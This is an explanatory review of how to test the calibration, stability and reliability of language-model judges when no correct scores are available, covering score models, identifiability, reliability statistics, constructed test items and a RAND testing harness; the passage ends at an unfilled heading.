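# Testing the Calibration and Consistency of Language Model Scores Without Ground Truth

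## How language models are used as scorers, and what can go wrong with their scores

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM judge, or autograder, is an LLM prompted to score or compare pieces of work, such as school essays or a chatbot's answers to medical questions. Its main appeal is that it saves time and money. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that LLM judges were in several cases at least as accurate as people with no expert training, for less than a thousandth of the time and money.

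People now act on these scores in settings where nobody has recorded the correct scores to compare them with. They need another way to find out whether to trust the model's scores.

### From an item to a number

A judge needs an item, which is one piece of work, and instructions. The instructions usually contain a rubric, which describes what earns credit, and a scale, which sets the permitted scores, such as pass/fail or 1 to 10. In the simplest set-up that Dev and colleagues tested, a single prompt contains everything. The task and scale stay the same, while the question and answer change with each item.

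A language model returns its score as text. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a line with the word "Score" and an integer from 1 to 10. A small program, the parser, searches the reply for that line and keeps the integer. This step can fail often. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, asked the model Gemini 2.5 Pro for verdicts in free text and could not extract one from about 24% of the replies. The later runs used a reply format that the hosting service enforces.

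In single-item scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge scores one item at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two items and picks the better one. Comparing is often easier than scoring, for people as well as models. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys judged answers at known levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored answers with a rubric.

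But a ranking does not show whether a student has passed. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on real students' mathematical solutions, assigns single-item scoring to tasks that need an absolute level, such as grading and feedback. Often there is no second item to compare. Pairwise judges also have faults, including a tendency to favor the answer in a particular position.

### Why the same request can return different numbers

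A language model writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a judge is about to write its score, and the probabilities are 0.6 for "7", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "6". If ten requests reached this point, about six would return "7", three would return "8" and one would return "6".

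Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the chance of a "7" in the example rises from 0.6 to about 0.78, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token. If the judge writes out an analysis before the score, the draws in the analysis matter too, because a different word early on can lead to a different analysis and so to a different score. In a check described in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread (standard deviation) of five scores for the same item was 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1.

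Temperature 0 does not remove all the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the rest mainly to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order depends on how many requests the server handles together, which customers cannot control. Many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, do not offer temperature 0.

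A researcher can sometimes avoid the final draw. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) took the probabilities that two of their judges gave to the digits 1 to 5 and used them to compute a weighted average of the digits. The same calculation gives 7.2 for the example above. This method works only if the provider discloses the probabilities, and they could not get them for Gemini. Most users see one integer and cannot tell from it whether scoring the same item again (a repeat) would have given the same result.

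### The judge configuration

A language model's scores come from a judge configuration, which is the combination of model version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings, parser and hosting service. The question of whether "GPT" or "Claude" is a good judge is therefore too vague to test. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also lists, for each configuration, the rule that ends the reply and the program that formats the prompt for the model.

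Small changes to a judge model's prompt can change its scores substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts around one definition of harm and had the same judge model use each one to classify responses to HarmBench, a safety test of 400 requests for harmful behaviour. The judge classified 13.3% of the chatbot DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another, although the responses were identical. Most of the variation came from surface wording. Even prompts with the same structure and framing produced rates that differed by up to 20 percentage points.

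The scale a judge is given also affects its scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge model, criteria and answers fixed, changed only the range of permitted scores, and converted the results to a common 0–100 scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for chatbots, the average was 97.4 when the judge scored from 0 to 5, 93.3 when it scored from 0 to 100, and 89.9 when it scored from 0.74 to 1.48, a range nobody would choose in practice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its score options can also shift the scores.

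Changing one part of a judge creates a new judge, and test results for the old one may not carry over. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, chose its judge by comparing eleven configurations of four models, with three runs each, against 402 human decisions. The chosen configuration agreed with the humans 84% of the time. Users do not always control when a judge changes. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the hosting platform withdrew the older one during the study.

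### Where the scores go, and why correct ones are missing

Several well-known leaderboards use LLM judges to rank chatbots. On MT-Bench, a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, while on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, it compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. Developers cite the results when they release new models.

Judge scores are also used to train models. Liu and colleagues studied a method in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them against a rubric, and the training procedure uses the scores as the reward. They trained the same small model with five different judges and one set of rubrics. Its results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the gap between the best and worst results was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge. The HealthBench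 scores also came from an LLM judge. Judges can filter data as well. Dev and colleagues had one model write examples aimed at a given score, had a second model score them, and kept only those where the two agreed.

In education, scores affect individual students. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) scored trial examination essays from two full national cohorts in Estonia and found that the automated scores tended to fall within the range of the human ones. However, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) covers a study that found the tendency described in its title, at a time when universities are looking for ways to reduce markers' workloads.

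Safety evaluation has the same volume problem. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that human grading is slow and expensive and that the number of evaluations keeps growing. It adds that researchers need to assess an LLM judge on the particular task before relying on it.

The obvious way to assess a judge is to compare its scores with correct ones. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code, but an essay or a long biology answer has to be read by someone qualified, and such people are scarce. One of the biology benchmarks that Dev and colleagues used has 48 items, each graded by three experts with doctorates.

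Experts also do not agree closely enough for one expert's score to serve as ground truth. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite a 1997 study of British psychology degrees that compared the marks two examiners gave to the same work. In compulsory units the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell together exactly. Without human scores, researchers can be unable to resolve a disagreement between a model's scores. Zhang showed that the twelve prompts gave different rates of harm, and says that the experiment cannot identify the most accurate one.

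### The faults, in plain words

Instability is variation in the scores a judge gives the same item, such as a 6 for an essay on one request and an 8 on the next. Clustering occurs across items, when a judge gives most essays a 7 or an 8 even though they differ in quality, leaving much of the scale unused.

Inflation means that scores are on average higher than the items deserve, and deflation means that they are lower. A judge's general tendency to inflate or deflate scores is usually called leniency or severity. Insensitivity is a failure to respond to a real difference in quality, such as when a student adds two missing arguments to an essay and the score does not change. More often the score changes, but by less than it should, which is called compression.

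A calibrated judge gives scores that match the quality they are meant to measure at every level of the scale. Corsi and colleagues had three leading models of March 2026 mark 761 undergraduate assignments from three universities, and all three scored the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. Because these errors offset each other in an average, a judge can look unbiased overall while misjudging work at both ends of the scale.

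Without more information, a high average score could mean either that the answers were excellent or that the judge was lenient. In Ayyagari's runs on MT-Bench, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 9.58 out of 10. Ayyagari also found that scores on this benchmark differed by about two points depending on the judge, so at least one judge's scores were too high or too low.

Human examiners have these problems too. Researchers were measuring severity, unstable marks and a pull towards the middle of the scale in human marking decades before language models were used to grade. In a 1990 study cited by Corsi and colleagues, pairs of markers scored the same university examination answers blind, and their marks correlated at only 0.47 to 0.72. Much of the vocabulary and many of the statistics now used to assess language model scores come from this older research on human examiners.

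A judge's scores can be reliable without being valid. Scores are reliable if a second measurement would give about the same result. More exactly, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items and not from measurement error. Validity is the degree to which scores measure what they are said to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run a school assessment company that uses AI judges, illustrate the difference in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026) with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would give a pupil the same score, so the marking is reliable, but the score is a poor measure of how well the pupil writes. Similarly, an AI judge could reward length alone and still give the same scores every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, that still had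 a severe bias towards answers in one position.

### A running example

The judge and scores in this example are invented. The rubric awards one point for each of ten elements on a checklist, so the correct score for an answer is the number of elements it contains. A tester has written five answers, which contain two, four, six, eight and ten elements. These are constructed items, meaning the tester knows their quality before the judge scores them. The judge scores each answer four times under the same configuration.

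| Elements in the answer | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 | Repeat 3 | Repeat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

*Invented scores from one judge configuration, on a scale of 0 to 10.*

The judge's scores roughly rise with the number of elements in the answer, but they are neither accurate nor consistent. The weakest answer's score varies between requests and is always too high. The answer with four elements gets the same wrong score each time. Most of the scores in the table are sevens and eights. Leniency alone doesn't explain the errors, because the complete answer never receives the 10 it should, and on two of the four repeats it scores no better than an answer with two elements missing.

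## What a test without correct answers can and cannot show

The faults a test can find depend on what the tester knows about the items. In the running example, the faults are easy to see because the tester knows how many elements each answer contains. Without that knowledge, the tester would see only scores between 4 and 9, which could just as well come from a fair judge marking reasonably good answers.

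### Two meanings of calibration

Some judges report probabilities. For example, a safety judge might estimate the probability that each chatbot reply is harmful. The judge is calibrated if 80% of the replies it scores 0.8 are harmful, and the same holds for every other probability it reports.

Other judges rate quality on a scale. Their scores match quality at every level of the scale if the average score at each quality q equals q, though individual scores can still be too high or too low.

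A judge can meet one definition of calibration and fail the other. Suppose half of the answers deserve a 4 and half deserve a 6, and each score is equally likely to be two points too low, correct or two points too high. The ratings are calibrated because the two groups' average scores are 4 and 6. But the answers that receive a 6 are an even mix of the two groups, so their average quality is only 5. Conversely, suppose 30% of replies are harmful and a judge gives every reply a 30% probability of being harmful. Its probabilities are calibrated, but they don't distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones.

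Both definitions compare the judge's output with the truth. For ratings, somebody must also decide what each score means. A checklist settles this, because an answer with seven of the ten elements deserves a 7. If a prompt only asks for "persuasiveness from 1 to 10", there may be no fact about which essays deserve a 7.

### A model of a single score

A simple model separates the ways in which a score can go wrong:

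score = a + b·q + e + noise

Here q is the item's quality, on the same scale as the score. The judge adds the offset, a, to every score. The stretch, b, is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one point, so a value below 1 means compression. The term e is an error the judge repeats whenever it scores that item, perhaps because the item is long or contains an impressive phrase. The noise varies between repeats and averages zero. A judge is calibrated if a is 0, b is 1 and e averages zero at every level of quality.

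In the running example, the average scores for the five answers are 5, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The best-fitting straight line has an offset of 4.8 and a stretch of 0.4. For the answer with two elements, the line gives 5.6 and the judge's average was 5, so e is about −0.6. For the answer with four elements, e is about +0.6. The line's scores are correct at a quality of 8, too high for worse answers and too low for better ones.

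The model is a simplification. Real scores are whole numbers and stop at the top of the scale, so the true relation is often curved. With only one answer at each level, a tester cannot tell a curve from errors specific to individual items.

### What scores alone leave open

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if no two values of it could produce the same data. When a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

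A tester who has the judge's scores for many items, but does not know the quality of any of them, can measure the judge's noise well by having it score one item several times. Because a, b, q and e stay the same, all of the variation between the repeats is noise. The average of the repeats approaches a + b·q + e, but further repeats do not separate that sum into its parts. In the running example, the judge gave four sevens to an answer that deserved a 4, but a perfect judge would have given the same scores to an answer that deserved a 7. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

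Scoring more items doesn't solve the problem either. The scores would be the same if every item were one point better and the offset were b lower. The stretch is just as uncertain, because a judge that compresses its scores can give very different answers the same scores that an accurate judge would give similar ones. The table shows three explanations that all predict average scores of 5.6, 6.4, 7.2, 8.0 and 8.8.

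| Explanation | Offset a | Stretch b | Quality of the five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, compressed judge | 4.8 | 0.4 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Slightly more lenient judge, weaker answers | 5.2 | 0.4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Perfect judge, similar answers | 0 | 1 | 5.6, 6.4, 7.2, 8.0, 8.8 |

*Three explanations of the same scores, leaving out e and the noise.*

The repeated error e causes the same difficulty, which is easy to overlook because statistical software will still produce an estimate. Many judges prefer elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to estimate the effect of elaboration in the statistical model and subtract it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot work from pairwise comparisons alone. In the usual model, the judge's preference depends on the difference in quality between two answers plus a coefficient, c, times the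 difference in elaboration. If we add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from c, every predicted verdict stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether the judge overrates elaborate answers or those answers really are better.

Tests on 48 sets of real verdicts confirmed this. Every value of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The software's estimate came from the model's built-in assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The correction improved results on one benchmark, where that assumption was close enough to the truth, and made them worse on two others. A tester can, however, detect a preference for the first or second position by swapping the order of the same two answers and seeing whether the verdict changes.

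### What a second judge adds

Suppose a second judge scores the same five answers and averages 5.2, while the first averages 7.2. If both judges have the same stretch, the comparison shows that the first is two points more lenient than the second, but not whether either is correct. The first might be two points too lenient and the second correct, the second might be two points too severe and the first correct, or both might be too lenient by different amounts.

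The many-facet Rasch model, which testing specialists use to compare human examiners, has the same limit. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to nine language models that rated hate speech in social media comments on a ten-question survey. For any two neighbouring response options, the model sets the log-odds of the higher one equal to the comment's hatefulness, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that option. The ratings depend only on differences between these terms, so the zero point is arbitrary.

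Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one scale to human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. To compare the scales, they had to give one question the same difficulty on both. The scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the language models needed much stronger evidence than people did to endorse the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models directly on the human scale to measure each model's severity relative to people. This is useful if human ratings are the accepted standard, but it doesn't show whether people are too severe or too lenient.

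Agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 in panels of copies of one Qwen3 model.

Disagreement can prove more, because the worse of two judges must be wrong by at least half the gap between their scores. If they give an essay a 5 and an 8, at least one is off by 1.5 points or more, whatever the correct score is. Given Ayyagari's two-point gap on MT-Bench, at least one judge was off by about a point or more.

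*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning into an alarm for judges that choose from a fixed set of labels. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every label. A program then goes through every possible combination of how many items have each correct label, and checks whether all the judges could have reached the minimum. If no combination makes this possible, at least one judge falls below the minimum on at least one label. The alarm never goes off by mistake, provided that the items do have correct labels.

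The worked example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the possible verdicts are the first answer, the second answer and a tie. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. A panel of the benchmark's creators gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times. Suppose that, for each verdict, both graders were right on more than a share x of the items where that verdict is correct. GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times, so that verdict is correct for fewer than 4/x items. Likewise, a tie is correct for fewer than 3/x items, and because the panel chose the second answer only 10 times, that verdict is correct for fewer than 10/x. The three counts add up to 25, so 17/x must be more than 25 and x must be below 0.68. Therefore, for at least one verdict, at least one grader was right on no more than 68% of the items where that verdict is correct.

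*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives a much lower limit of 46% for this example, but the counts do not support it. If the correct verdict was the first answer 6 times, the second 15 times and a tie 4 times, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label.

The method is sound, but it cannot identify which judge has failed or detect an error that all of the judges share. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which does not show what is burning. Older statistical methods, starting with Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on doctors' errors, estimate each judge's error rate. In their basic form, they assume that judges err independently, but the correlations among copies of Qwen3 show how wrong this assumption can be.

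### What constructed items add

If the tester built the items and so knows q, the tester can estimate the offset and stretch. Two levels of quality are enough to draw a line, and more levels show whether the line is straight. In the running example, this method gives an offset of 4.8 and a stretch of 0.4. To estimate e, the tester needs several different items at each level, to see how far the judge's average score for one item differs from its average for others of the same quality.

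Suppose the tester knows that each answer has two more elements than the last, but not how many the first one has. The tester can still calculate the stretch of 0.4 from the scores, because adding the same number to every q does not change the slope. The offset remains unknown, so the tester could detect compression but not leniency.

Sometimes the tester knows only that two items are equally good. Xu and colleagues used such pairs to solve the problem of elaborate answers. They wrote a brief and an elaborate version of the same content, so any preference between the two had to come from the judge. Adding these pairs to the data made it possible to determine c from the comparisons.

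These results apply to the constructed items. Extending them to real items requires assuming that the judge treats both kinds alike. Suppose the judge from the example gives a real answer a 7. With an offset of 4.8 and a stretch of 0.4, the answer's estimated quality is (7 − 4.8)/0.4, or 5.5. Now suppose the judge scores real answers one point lower than constructed answers of the same quality, perhaps because the real ones are less plainly written. The offset for real answers is then 3.8, and the estimate should be 8. The one-point error in the offset changes the estimate by 2.5 points because the correction for compression divides by 0.4, which magnifies any error in the offset.

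Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a related problem with measuring a judge's errors on one model's answers and using the result to correct another model's scores. The corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence, as happened in a case study on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Since a correction can fail to carry over from one model's real answers to another's, it may also fail to carry over from constructed answers to real ones.

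A small set of real items with trusted scores, known as anchor items, can test this premise, but constructed items alone cannot. Xu and colleagues used anchor items to decide whether to apply their correction for a given judge and task. With ten or more anchor items, their check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, although they put the upper bound on the true rate at 6%.

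### When a reliability statistic describes the items

An evaluator can compute some statistics from one round of scoring without correct answers. Each gives a figure between 0 and 1 that looks like a grade for the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests three of these statistics on constructed items and finds that a perfect judge would have received much the same figures.

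Zhu built a bank of 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. A distractor, which is a sentence on the same topic that does not earn the point, often replaced a missing element. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to decide whether each element was present. One answer about refrigerators had a distractor in which evaporation releases heat into the interior, when it actually absorbs heat. The judge rejected this distractor but gave credit for an expansion valve, which the answer never mentions.

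The parser extracted a full set of verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers. Of these verdicts, 4.72% were wrong, and nearly all the wrong ones were too generous. The judge marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present but only 0.1% of the present ones as missing, which made its totals 0.46 points too high on average. Its totals still had a correlation of 0.921 with the correct totals.

The first statistic, KR-20, dates from 1937. Testing specialists use it to check whether the questions in an exam rank the candidates consistently. Here the answers take the place of the candidates, and the checklist elements take the place of the exam questions. For K elements, where p is the share of answers that contain a given element:

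KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

If the elements occurred independently of one another, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of p(1 − p), and KR-20 would be 0. KR-20 rises when some answers contain many elements and others contain few. For the correct verdicts in Zhu's bank, the sum is about 2.47 and the variance about 4.67, so KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52.

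Zhu got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct ones. A perfect scorer would therefore have got almost the same figure as the judge, so 0.52 does not measure the judge's reliability. The match was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent of each other, they would have lowered the figure to about 0.47, but they tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it again. Zhu also could not rule out a difference of about 0.07 in either direction, because the data had answers to only 13 questions left.

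Simulations show more directly how much the figure depends on the choice of items. Zhu varied both how much the answers differed in quality and how often the judge made a mistake.

| Spread of quality among the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
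| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

*Average KR-20 in simulations by Zhu. At a spread of 0, each answer has a 50% chance of containing any element. At 0.8, this chance ranges from 10% to 90% between answers.*

At the error rate Zhu measured, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which items are chosen. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time gets 0.457 on varied answers, slightly more than the 0.451 that a judge with half that error rate gets on a narrower set. Testing specialists have long known this effect as restriction of range. When the items hardly differ, even small errors make up a large share of the total variation in scores.

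Zhu recommends computing every statistic a second time on perfect scores, which is easy with constructed items because their perfect scores are already known. If the result is about the same, the statistic does not describe the judge. The other two statistics also failed this check. The dependability index, which an evaluator might mistake for the chance of a correct pass or fail decision, was between 0.54 and 0.68 for perfect scores, depending on the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how well a pass or fail would hold up if the checklist were a different sample of elements, was between 0.75 and 0.85. The real judge's pass or fail decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time.

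The study is limited by its use of one judge, which scored each answer once. The parser could not read some verdicts, and counting them all as errors would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. The elements also appeared word for word in the answers, which makes the task easier than most real marking. These limits do not affect the main argument, because the figures for perfect scores do not depend on the judge.

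### Rewording the prompt

Another approach is to change the judge's prompt slightly and see what happens to the scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built a two-phase test around this idea in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. The first phase needs no human scores, while the second compares the judge with people.

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that testing specialists use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Choi and colleagues replaced the student with the item being judged, and the questions with four versions of one prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their graded response model gives the probability that an item of quality θ receives a score of at least k:

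P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which an item has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination, α, controls how sharply this chance rises with quality. With an α of 2, an item one unit above the threshold has an 88% chance of scoring k or more. Each version of the prompt has its own thresholds and discrimination, but an item's quality is the same under all four versions.

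The first phase produces two statistics. Prompt consistency measures whether the scores keep the same meaning when the prompt's wording changes. For each version of the prompt, Choi and colleagues calculated how much estimated quality varied among items with the same score. They divided the standard deviation of this figure across the four versions by its mean, and accepted a result of up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They required a value of at least 0.7, a convention from psychological testing.

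The tests covered seven models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 families, which scored summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and generated images. No model passed on every criterion. GPT-4o met both thresholds on three of the four criteria for summaries, but on none of the six for images. Prompt consistency on the images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 across the seven models, so even the best result missed the threshold, although marginal reliability was high, at 0.80 to 0.96. More detailed instructions usually made the models less sensitive to how the prompt was worded.

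In the second phase, Choi and colleagues also fitted the model to human scores and compared the results. One measure compares the judge's gap in estimated quality between the highest-scored and lowest-scored items with the human gap. Another measures how far apart the two distributions of estimated quality are. On text, the judges' estimates generally rose with the human scores, though on a different scale, and judge and human scores correlated moderately (0.2 to 0.5). On images, the correlations were close to zero, and in some cases the judges' estimates fell as the human scores rose.

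The image results show why the first phase cannot replace the second. Choi and colleagues describe θ as the item's genuine quality because it is what the scores from all four versions of the prompt have in common. But the same judge gives all four scores, so θ also includes any error the judge repeats across the versions, such as rewarding length. The scores also don't determine the zero point or unit of θ. Choi and colleagues set these by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first phase cannot detect a judge that is too lenient with every item.

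Zhu objects to their claim that a judge with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Like KR-20, marginal reliability depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the uncertainty in a judge's estimates has a variance of 0.3. On items whose estimated quality has a variance of 0.9, marginal reliability is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75, and the judge passes. On more similar items, with a variance of 0.3, it is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the same judge fails.

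Choi and colleagues' results support the objection. All seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when they judged whether dialogue responses were understandable, a criterion with only two possible scores. A shared problem with the criterion or the items is a more likely explanation than seven incapable judges, especially since most of the same models scored above 0.7 on other criteria for the same dialogues. The scale also matters, as GPT-4o's marginal reliability when rating how natural the responses sounded was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Zhu agrees that changing the prompt provides information about the judge that KR-20 does not, but recommends directly reporting how much the wording changes the scores, along with a measure of how much the items differ.

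## How to build test items whose quality is known

A tester can know an item's quality in advance by writing it to a plan or changing an existing item in a controlled way. The table shows six kinds of constructed item. All the examples start from one invented answer to why pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain: "Air pressure is lower at altitude. Water therefore boils below 100 °C. Cooler water cooks the pasta more slowly."

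| Constructed item | Example | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact clones | The same answer twice | Declares a tie, or gives both copies the same score |
| Blank input | An empty answer, or one made only of spaces | Gives the lowest score, or declares a tie between two blanks |
| Edit that preserves meaning | The answer with blank lines between the sentences, or in other words | Gives the same score as before |
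| Edit that changes meaning | "Water therefore boils above 100 °C" | Gives a lower score |
| Text degraded by stated amounts | A tenth of the words deleted, then a third | Lowers the score as the damage grows |
| Quality ladder | The first sentence, then the first two, then all three | Raises the score at every step |

*Six kinds of constructed item.*

### What each kind of item can test

Exact clones show whether a judge picks a winner between two identical options. The judge sees both copies in one request, whereas repeats use separate requests. The test works only if the judge may answer "tie". *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls picking a winner in this case "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness.

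Blank inputs test how the judge configuration handles a missing answer, such as when a chatbot crashes. Testers should report results for blanks separately from those for ordinary clones, because a single average can hide differences between the two. One model that Usami and colleagues tested always declared a tie between ordinary clones but always picked a winner between blanks.

Whether an edit preserves an answer's quality depends on the rubric. A paraphrase shouldn't change the score if the rubric counts facts, but it might if the rubric assesses style. A shortened answer deserves a higher score if the rubric rewards concision.

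When an edit changes the meaning, the tester usually knows which way the score should move, but not how far. If the rubric awards one point for each correct statement, though, the false boiling point should lower the score by exactly one point. If the rubric covers only "overall quality", the tester can expect a lower score but can't say how much lower.

Texts degraded by stated amounts have the same limitation, because the tester knows the order of quality but not how many points a text should lose for each amount of damage. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) used a program to cut sentences from the end of an answer, shuffle the sentences, change numbers, delete names or repeat sentences as padding, each at two strengths. The padded answers are worse but longer, so they reveal judges that reward length. *DHP Benchmark* damages texts at the level of characters (typing errors), words (grammatical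 errors, swapped names) and sentences (reordering, false statements). It then uses a statistical test on matched pairs to check whether the damaged texts score lower than the originals.

A quality ladder can provide answers whose order of quality is known. Each answer contains everything in the one below it plus one more element that the rubric requires, so the higher answer is always better by that rubric. Usami and colleagues wrote ladders for ten tasks, each with five required elements.

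Adding elements normally makes an answer longer, so a judge that rewarded only length would appear to rank answers correctly by quality. To prevent this, Usami and colleagues kept the two answers in every pair within about 7% of each other in length. When the gap in quality was largest, the better answer was four words shorter in all ten tasks.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

The Judge Reliability Harness (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) is free software from RAND that builds several of these tests for any judge. It starts from answers whose correct scores are already recorded. One language model (GPT-4o mini in the paper's experiments) edits the answers, and a second (usually Gemini 3 Pro) checks that each edited answer deserves its intended score. A person can then accept, correct or reject the edited answer.

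The edits that preserve meaning are three layout changes, a paraphrase, a longer version, and a shorter version. The main edit that changes meaning rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict flips, for example from harmless to harmful. The software also submits unedited copies to check for instability. For rubrics with several levels, a model writes new answers aimed at each score, and tries again at a higher temperature if the checking model does not confirm that score.

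Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by school students, which the judges scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain chatbot responses to harmful or dangerous requests. AgentHarm contains records of AI agents working through harmful tasks in several steps. The last three benchmarks require a yes-or-no verdict.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
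|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 37% | 48% | 53% | 53% |
| HarmBench | 61% | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| FORTRESS | 69% | 70% | 63% | 79% |
| AgentHarm | 81% | 91% | 81% | 91% |

*Share of verdicts that matched the expected score, averaged over the tests. Claude is Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm and Sonnet 4.5 elsewhere.*

No judge did well on every benchmark, and Llama, the cheapest, matched or beat the others on nearly all of them. The figures for PERSUADE are low partly because it uses a six-point scale, and a judge that is one point off gets no credit.

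Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce reliability more than changes of wording or meaning. Their figures support this only weakly, because they compare each verdict with the expected score and not with the same judge's verdict on the unedited answer. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score on 35% to 53% of the essays with a changed layout, but on only 38% of the unedited copies. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the match rate more than layout changes did. The judges matched the expected score on 58% of the paraphrases, 73% to 83% of the answers with a changed layout, and 83% of the unedited copies. Only HarmBench fits the conclusion, with 50% to 62% for layout changes, 72% for paraphrases and 68% for unedited copies. To measure the effect of an edit, a tester should have the same judge score the original and the edited version, and compare the two scores.

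The tests were also small. Most used about ten items, so one item could move a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

The judges matched the flipped verdicts 50% of the time on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench. Guessing would be right about half the time. The judges may have missed the changes, or the edited answers may not have deserved the new verdict. On AgentHarm, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records that a model had edited to introduce a violation, mainly because the model's safety training made it less likely to write harmful text. On the other three benchmarks, the reviewers accepted every edit unchanged.

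### Can damaged texts replace human ratings?

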